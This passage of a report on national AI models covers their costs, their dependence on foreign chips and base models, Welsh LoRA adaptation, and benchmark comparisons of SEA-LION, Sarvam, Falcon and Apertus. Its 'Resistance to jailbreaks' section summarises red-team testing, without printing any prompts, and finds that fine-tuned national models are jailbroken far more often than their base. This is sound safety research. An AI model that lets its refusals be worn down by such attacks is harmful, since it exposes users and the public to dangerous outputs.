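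Yet building is expensive because of the trial runs and the need to keep replacing models, not because of the final training run. The makers of DeepSeek V3 and of the American OLMo models both price their chip time at about $2 an hour. At that rate, the 6 million chip-hours behind Apertus 70B would cost $12 million, which a rich country can easily afford. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model, including trial runs, takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run. Commercial companies also replace their models within months to about a year, so a government that wants to keep up has to keep paying. Lu and colleagues suggest the market value of a company that has already built a competitive model as a rough guide to the budget. Mistral's market value is more than €21 billion.

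### How far behind the models are

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Mistral Large 4 scores highest of the six projects' models. Its preview scored 38 in October 2026, when the leading models had reached 53 on a slightly earlier version of the index. It ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). It was the best model from outside the United States and China, but *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) lists open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek ahead of it.

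On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a new version in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers, which makes it harder to train a model for them. The Mistral preview fell to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which was written by AI agents, but Artificial Analysis' own page, *Mistral*, also lists the preview at 25 and puts the finished model at 26. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, so the older tests had probably scored open models too highly in general. The exception may be Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis put the gap between closed and open models at only 3 to 12 points when it counted Kimi as open, and Moonshot has since released the weights. The strongest model a government could adapt is therefore probably Chinese.

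Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that Sarvam 105B scored 18 in April, again on an older version of the index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 33 with about half as many active parameters. Sarvam's model did better on tasks that require using software tools, beating some models with higher overall scores. Its worst fault was guessing at facts instead of declining to answer. Neither Sarvam 105B nor the first Apertus 70B has a score on the new version, but Mistral Small 4 fell from 27 in April to 4 on it, so Sarvam's model would probably be near the bottom.

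These rankings miss much of what national models are for. Raschka (2026), who tracks the designs of open models, notes that the new index consists mainly of English text tasks and doesn't fully assess multilingual ability. Supporters also reply that many public tasks don't need a frontier model. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security in Washington, makes this point about Apertus, which the Swiss canton of Ticino uses to translate confidential documents. AI Singapore cut its largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion for version 4 because users in Southeast Asia said they preferred smaller models, which cost less to run.

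This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a model below the frontier is useless. It is a weaker answer to the sceptics, because for tasks that don't need a frontier model, a ministry can run gpt-oss or Google's Gemma on its own machines and pay only for the machines. Building a national model is worthwhile only if it handles the country's language or law noticeably better, or if the country gains something else, such as engineers who know how to train models.

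### Foreign chips and foreign base models

CNAS's Sovereign AI Index also measures how much governments depend on others. It covers projects since 2023 outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

The first version, with data up to January 2026, held 139 projects, of which 50 were for language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), by one of that version's three authors, breaks down these 50. Forty disclosed their method: 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. Llama was the most common base, with 14 uses, followed by Mistral with 7, Gemma with 6 and Alibaba's Qwen with 5. Projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland have built on Mistral, France's national model.

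By June 2026 the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, about 63 of them for models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts the share of models trained from scratch at about 40%, the highest yet, and finds that three-fifths of the foreign base models were American. The index itself lists only 21 projects from scratch, or about a third. The higher figure may include projects that also adapted existing models. By either count, the number trained from scratch has roughly doubled each year, which CNAS attributes to fear of being cut off. Trends for particular base models are less reliable. For example, Chavez dates Qwen's first use to SEA-LION in late 2023, but AI Singapore only added a Qwen edition in 2025.

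Training a model from scratch removes the need for a foreign base model but not for foreign chips. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, but on 3,800 Nvidia chips. Sarvam depended on Nvidia for more than chips, since Nvidia says its engineers helped build the Indian models and that Sarvam trained them with Nvidia software. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence on the United States from one layer of technology to another.

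That conclusion is a little too strong, because the layers have different risks. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours. Chips a country has already installed keep working after an export ban, much as downloaded weights do. A ban would hurt slowly, as the chips aged and the country couldn't replace them or buy more.

The supply of new weights is a more immediate worry for countries that adapt existing models. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said after internal safety reviews that the company's Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Chavez adds that Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach. If both companies stopped releasing weights, the makers of many national models would need a new base. They haven't fully stopped. Artificial Analysis still listed a very large Qwen model as open-weight in September, and by October its index included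 a model called Muse Spark Open. But either company can change course with its next release, and Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed.

Supporters reply that nobody can recall weights a country has already downloaded. They can also point out that national projects add to the supply of open weights, since 43 of the 50 projects in the first index had released theirs or promised to. A model trained from scratch that looks like poor value for one country may still be useful to others, as Apertus was to SEA-LION's developers.

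CNAS instead wants Washington to become the "sovereign partner of choice" and help other countries build their AI with American technology. That goal gives it a reason to stress how much those countries already rely on American technology, although anyone can check its list project by project. CNAS also tells Washington that no country, not even a close ally, will accept complete dependence on American AI, which is much of what supporters of national models have been saying.

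### Adapting a model: Welsh in nine hours

Jupiter-N shows how cheap adaptation can be. Drayson, who works at Locai Labs and University College London, started from Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active. Nvidia publishes the model's training data as well as its weights, which avoids the usual problem of not knowing how a foreign model was made. Nemotron didn't officially support Welsh, so Drayson wanted to add it, along with some knowledge of British customs and more skill at operating a computer through typed commands.

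He used a form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. Suppose W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns. The adapted model uses

W + 2BA

in its place, where B has d rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and k columns. Only A and B change during training. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

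Of the Welsh examples, 37,500 came from professional translators' Welsh and English versions of laws and of debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Another 20,000 were chat conversations that an Alibaba model translated into Welsh. Drayson had the unmodified Nemotron write about a fifth of all the examples, so that the model would forget less of what it could already do. Welsh made up only about 6% of the 712 million training tokens, and most of the total concerned computer commands.

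The final training took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight chips, or 74 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $150, not counting trial runs and data preparation. The model's score rose from 54% to 72% on a Welsh test of elementary science, and from 56% to 61.25% on a broader test of knowledge. Its mathematics score held steady.

The Welsh tests have only 50 and 400 questions, though, so the gains amount to 9 and 21 more correct answers. Neither gain on its own quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. An earlier trial on a smaller Nemotron model also showed a gain, from 29% to 37.5% on the broader test, which makes a real improvement likely. Drayson acknowledges that the model's Welsh hasn't had extensive human review and may be weak in informal conversation.

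He offers the method as a template for any country, but few languages the size of Welsh have anything like the bilingual parliament in Wales, which pays for translation. In the small-model trial, however, most of the gain came after Drayson added the machine-translated conversations, so a language without translated parliamentary records could still benefit if an existing model translates into it well.

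SEA-LION's builders needed a method that takes more computation, because they wanted to add several languages that the model could barely use. They continued Llama's pretraining on 200 billion tokens for their 70-billion-parameter version. By the 6 × N × D rule, this takes one seventy-fifth of the computation behind Apertus 70B. The chip-hours that Lu and colleagues list, about 76,000 against 6 million, give almost the same ratio. Continued pretraining is still affordable for most governments, and it gives their engineers more practice than a nine-hour run does.

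### Specialising and pooling

A country can also build for a narrow purpose. Lu and colleagues advise governments to focus on areas where public trust or local knowledge matters more, rather than compete in areas such as programming, where a few companies already dominate. Singapore has trained a model called Phoenix on government policies and legal documents. CNAS lists a shipbuilding model in South Korea and a financial one in Taiwan. These industries hold data that foreign companies can't get, which gives a local model a better chance of being the best in its field.

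Pooling money is the only one of these proposals that aims at large models. The European Union's OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 as a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, led from Charles University in Prague. It set out to train open models from scratch for all the EU's official languages on a budget of €37.4 million, which is enough for a good research project but too little for a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed spending tens of billions of euros on a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva.

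Pooling computation would narrow the gap with the largest models but not close it. If 20 countries each contributed as much computation as Apertus 70B took, they would have about 126 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than any one of them could manage alone but a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. There is also plenty of duplicated effort to pool, since 40% of the countries in CNAS's index back just one project.

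But the members would have to agree on where to put the computers, which languages get the most data and who may use the model. A country that wants a model because it distrusts foreign control may not be satisfied with one vote in 20. Publishing the weights would partly solve this, because every member could keep a copy and adapt it. SEA-LION already works somewhat like this on a small scale. Thai and Indonesian partners help collect data and train models, and then make local versions.

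### How to choose

*Buy versus Build an LLM* and *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* both appeared in February 2026, and neither recommends one route for every country. Lu and colleagues base the choice on the task. If global companies already serve the main language well and the data isn't sensitive, buying is quick and cheap. Building makes more sense for neglected languages, secret material, and services that must keep running in a crisis. Heavy use also favours building, because suppliers charge for every token. Officials should ask early whether anyone will use the model. Three American companies hold 88% of the business market for models sold as an online service, so a state model faces stiff competition.

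A government can also combine the two by buying a model and connecting it to its own files. The system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can use local facts without retraining. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses a system like this to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. For legal questions, Lu and colleagues think this approach may be safer than building a model. They cite a chatbot that New York City developed for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable.

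Tanner and colleagues examine the AI supply chain, from minerals and electricity to applications, and conclude that almost no country can control all of it. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government lists its dependencies at each layer, fixes those it realistically can, and spreads the rest across several suppliers. It also writes contracts and technical standards that let it switch suppliers. Under this approach, a national model is one possible fix among many, and for some countries a second cloud supplier would do more good.

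Lu and colleagues give more weight to experience. A country that puts off learning to train models builds up what they call capability debt, and catching up gets harder even as computing gets cheaper. They therefore see value in small early projects, such as a pilot training run or a set of tests in the national language, which keep the option of building open without committing the country to it. A government can then set conditions for reconsidering whether to build, such as a supplier raising its prices or a major improvement in open models.

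## Whether national models serve their own countries better: tests and use

A model better suited to its country should answer more questions about that country correctly, write its language more naturally, or both. Supporters and sceptics disagree most about whether national models do this, which is also the easiest of their disagreements to test. The results so far mostly favour the sceptics, but national models sometimes improve on a foreign model that handled the language badly.

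### Exams in six languages

Chae and colleagues compared ten models across six languages, using between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language from naturalisation tests, school and civil service exams, and online quizzes. They ran each model five times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the national models, Llama3-8B (a small model from Meta) and GPT-4o (OpenAI's main model in 2024).

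| Exam | National model | Its score | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.1 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Korean | Exaone 7.8B (LG) | 44.8 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.7 | 37.9 | 87.6 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 81.9 | 98.1 |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 45.9 | 81.7 |

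The Norwegian and Thai results are the most informative because AI Sweden and SCBX both started from Llama3-8B, so comparing their models with it shows what the extra training added. On these exams it added nothing, even though SCBX had compiled the Thai exam itself. The extra training probably did no harm either, since the differences were only one question in Norwegian and three in Thai.

GPT-4o's lead of 27 to 34 points over the same two models is weaker evidence, because it was a far more expensive model to build. Supporters can point to Exaone, which had the best Korean score of the small models, seven points above Llama3-8B, and to Alibaba's Qwen2 models, the only national models to beat GPT-4o in their own language. The 72-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 both scored 85.3% in Chinese, about four questions ahead of GPT-4o. China has much more text and computing power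 than Sweden or Thailand, so its success is a poor guide to what smaller countries can achieve. In French, Mistral's large model came close to GPT-4o, but its 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.7%, below the 89.5% of a Chinese model of similar size.

Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it. The models answered questions about local customs and continued a passage from a well-known national novel. On Norwegian customs, AI Sweden's model scored 1.8 for how well its answers fitted the culture, compared with 2.9 for Llama3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-4o. Raters also found its Norwegian less fluent than Llama's. But its fluency rating was also the lowest in English, which suggests that AI Sweden had not fine-tuned it well for conversation in any language.

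National models did better in the Thai and Korean ratings. Typhoon scored 3.0 for fluency in Thai and Llama3-8B scored 1.0, although Llama's answers fitted Thai customs slightly better. Naver's HyperClovaX matched GPT-4o's fluency in Korean and beat it on cultural fit by 4.7 to 4.3 when continuing a Korean novel, but GPT-4o did better on questions about Korean customs. Local training seems to improve a model's writing more than its knowledge.

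These ratings are rough because only two or three people rated each of the six languages, 15 in all, and their agreement with one another was only fair or moderate. The models also date from 2024, and of the six projects, only Mistral and AI Sweden had models in the study. The test was not quite fair to AI Sweden, because its model's training data included Norwegian text but the study had no exam in Swedish.

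### SEA-LION and its base models

Newer tests also compare SEA-LION with its base model. In *DeepSEA*, a Google Research study, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) paid professional translators to extend existing tests to 12 Southeast Asian languages. They tested models including the 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION version 4, which AI Singapore built on Google's Gemma 3. The table shows results for the eight languages they class as low-resource, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese.

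| Task | Gemma 3 27B | SEA-LION v4 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 83.6 | 83.8 | 96.4 |
| Science (% correct) | 71.5 | 71.5 | 86.1 |
| Finding answers in a text (0–100) | 73.9 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Summarising (0–100) | 29.7 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| Translation errors (lower is better) | 6.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

AI Singapore's adaptation of Gemma made almost no difference on these tasks, so Han and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that regional pretraining is "a vital strategy". Both Gemma and the adapted model were clearly behind Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models.

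Google made the test and both of the models compared with SEA-LION here, but the near-tie with Gemma is hard to attribute to bias. The choice of tasks matters more. AI Singapore never promised that SEA-LION would be better at arithmetic, and a translated school mathematics problem doesn't measure whether a model understands a Burmese proverb or a Javanese form of address.

AI Singapore reports much larger gains for its latest models. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, the family that Drayson adapted to Welsh. AI Singapore tested them on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests for the region's languages and cultures. The 120-billion-parameter model scored 63.4, up from 49.3 for the Nemotron model it was based on, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 51.6, up from 46.1. The larger model improved most in Tamil and Burmese. Its continued pretraining used 32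 chips for less than eight days, or about 6,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of what Apertus 70B needed.

The developer, AI Singapore, ran this test itself, and some of the gain may come from better reasoning and instruction-following, which SEA-HELM also measures, rather than better language skills. After the continued pretraining, AI Singapore used a stronger model to correct the new models' answers token by token, which can improve reasoning and instruction-following in any language.

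The two sets of results are compatible if adaptation helps mainly where the base model is weak. Gemma 3 was already good at Southeast Asian languages. Nemotron's tokeniser alone puts it at a disadvantage, because it splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. If so, a government could get much of the benefit by choosing a better base model. AI Singapore's earlier edition, based on Alibaba's Qwen3, had already topped SEA-HELM among open models under 200 billion parameters, according to AI Singapore figures reported by Computer Weekly.

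### Sarvam on India

Sarvam AI reports the most impressive results of any national model. *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company's 105-billion-parameter model won 90% of head-to-head comparisons in 22 Indian languages. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into each language, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 judged the answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. This measures how well a model chats in Indian languages, but prompts translated from English barely test its knowledge of India.

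In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), based in Pune and Madras, tested that knowledge with 3,471 short factual questions about Indian history, law, culture, sport and other subjects, which they compiled from Indian textbooks and exam guides. In English, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B answered 62.2% correctly and Sarvam 30B 48.7%. The gap was larger in all nine Indian languages tested, ranging from 17 points to 28 in Hindi, where Gemma scored 66.9% and Sarvam 38.6%. Gemma did better in Hindi than in English, while Sarvam did ten points worse, a poor result for a model made for Indian languages.

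Sarvam 30B can reasonably be expected to know less than Gemma, because it uses only 2.4 billion parameters for each token, whereas Gemma uses all 31 billion and needs roughly thirteen times as much computation. The grading is a smaller concern. Another Gemma model judged the answers, but Jain and colleagues also searched the English answers for the exact words of the correct one, and Gemma still scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.9% in English, but the researchers had used it to write the questions, which may have helped it.

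The larger Sarvam model did better in *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of implied meaning. Native speakers wrote 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one, an aunt greets a latecomer in Punjabi by saying that the VIP has arrived and the programme can now start. All five models mistook this for a warm welcome. Sarvam 105B scored 77% on the multiple-choice questions, behind Gemma 4 31B at 86% and ahead of Command A, a similar-sized model from the Canadian company Cohere, at 74%. In Hindi, Sarvam led or tied for the lead on all five kinds of implied meaning, but each kind had about a dozen questions or fewer, so one answer could change the order.

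Sarvam's translations scored much lower, and in Malayalam they scored far below those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is suspicious because Sarvam was trained on Malayalam. Singh and colleagues limited every answer to 128 tokens, and a model that tends to reason before it answers might run out of space. A problem like this seems a likelier explanation than poor Malayalam, so the translation scores should be given little weight.

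Sarvam-M, the company's 2025 model, won two smaller comparisons. In 509 blind votes for *IndicTalk* (2026), people preferred its summaries in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Tamil to those of Llama 7B and Gemma 7B, which are both smaller and older models. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian culture and Gemma 2 27B scored 20%, but such round scores suggest that the test had very few questions. Neither comparison included Mistral Small, the model Sarvam-M is based on, so they cannot show what Sarvam added.

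It would help if Indian developers used the same tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that they have not widely adopted any single test of Indian languages, so each company can publish whichever results suit it.

### Falcon in Arabic

In *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, TII reports that its 34-billion-parameter model scores about 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of Arabic tests. That is higher than the score of Llama 3.3 70B, a model twice the size. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 71.7% and beats other models of up to about 10 billion parameters. The two Falcon models score about the same on a test of Arab culture, close to 80%, and the larger one does no better on dialects, where both score a little over 50%.

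Beating a model twice as large is an achievement if the result holds up, but TII is not neutral. Ahmed Alzubaidi and Hakim Hacid, who worked on the models, also helped write the post that introduced the leaderboard's second version. The comparison includes other open-weight models but not the best commercial ones.

An outside leaderboard gives a less favourable picture of Arabic models, but it included none of TII's Falcon models for Arabic. *HELM Arabic*, a Stanford project (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), ran models through seven Arabic tests. Open-weight models made for Arabic did worse than general multilingual ones, and the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The newest of the Arabic models dated from October 2024, before TII released its own, and Mai and colleagues say their age may explain the result. A commercial model from Arabic.AI came first overall, but the company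 also helped produce the leaderboard.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Adapting a model can make it less safe. Chae and colleagues made 750 jailbreak attempts on each of the smaller models in their study, and 15.6% succeeded against Llama3-8B. The success rate was two to three times as high for Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, the Thai and Nordic models derived from Llama3-8B. For models from companies with a mainly domestic market, rates ranged from 32.2% to 73.6%.

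Near the end of development, companies such as Meta train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Further training, even on harmless text, can weaken those refusals. A developer who starts from a version without this safety training has to supply all of it. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either the Thai or the Nordic model. The low adaptation prices cited in the case against building therefore omit the new safety training and tests that a government would also have to pay for.

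The attempts came from a single tool and covered only ten underlying requests, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large difference between the models and their base. The results also don't show that national models are unsafe in general. In *Inspect India Evals*, Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B each resisted 80% of jailbreaks, compared with 60% for Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, though this test also appears to have used very few items. Sarvam AI says it trained its 2026 models on general and India-specific risks, using jailbreaks it found through automated testing. That is more than Chae and colleagues found for the Thai and Nordic models, but a description of safety training is weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

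### Ticino's translator

Apertus has one of the best-documented public uses of any national model. Ticino, one of two Swiss cantons with Italian as an official language, has to translate many documents, many of them confidential, to and from German, French and other languages. Its employees may use online services such as DeepL, but they must first remove any sensitive details by hand. In March 2026 the canton announced a translator using Apertus that runs in its own data centre, as EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes.

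Artificialy, a local company, made the translator by fine-tuning Apertus 8B, the smaller Apertus model, on translations, some by humans, and on human feedback. In the company's tests, Apertus 8B scored 90% before this training and 94% after. Llama Scout, a much larger model from Meta, scored 91.4%. Apertus beat Llama Scout only after Artificialy had trained it for the task, and the published comparison includes no Llama model with the same training. Artificialy sells the tool and EPFL helped to build Apertus, so none of the parties is neutral.

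The result is still useful because a model small enough to run cheaply on the canton's own machines translated at least as well as a larger foreign one. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that even Apertus 70B usually scores below Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on knowledge and reasoning, but that hardly matters for translation.

Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that can also run locally, so confidentiality did not set Apertus apart. Rudi Belotti, who manages systems and user support at the canton's computer centre, said the openness of Apertus was an important reason for the switch, and that a public administration should use ethical software.

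The canton planned to start with about 100 employees who translate every day. Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, later told ti&m, a Swiss software company, that Ticino was using the model in its regular work and that the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich were running pilots. By then Apertus had more than 2.5 million downloads. That shows wide interest, but the number of users may be quite different, because one developer or automated system can download a model many times and one download can serve a whole government office. Jaggi said the team can't fully track use because anyone can run the model.

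### Other public and commercial use

Sarvam uses its models in its own products. The 30-billion-parameter model runs Samvaad, a platform businesses use to build conversational agents, and the larger one runs Indus, an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. SEA-LION has spread mainly through other developers. In Indonesia, the technology company GoTo and the telecoms operator Indosat built their Sahabat-AI models on it. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* reports that the project has also released more than 1 trillion tokens of Southeast Asian text, which can help developers who never use the model.

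TII says developers, researchers and students across the Arab world tried its first Arabic Falcon on real tasks. Their feedback exposed weaknesses in handling long documents, dialects and mathematics, which TII then tried to fix in Falcon-H1-Arabic. A local developer has more reason than a global company to act on complaints about Gulf or Egyptian dialect, a benefit that one-off tests don't measure.

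Whether many people will switch to a national model depends partly on what they want from AI. According to Anthropic research cited by Singh and colleagues, India has the second-highest number of AI users in the world, but they use it mostly for professional work, such as programming, and much less for everyday matters. Programmers have little need for a model that understands Punjabi sarcasm, so they will usually prefer the strongest general model. Singh and colleagues think everyday use would grow if models understood ordinary Indian speech better. That would give Sarvam an opening, although Google's model currently understands such speech best on their test.
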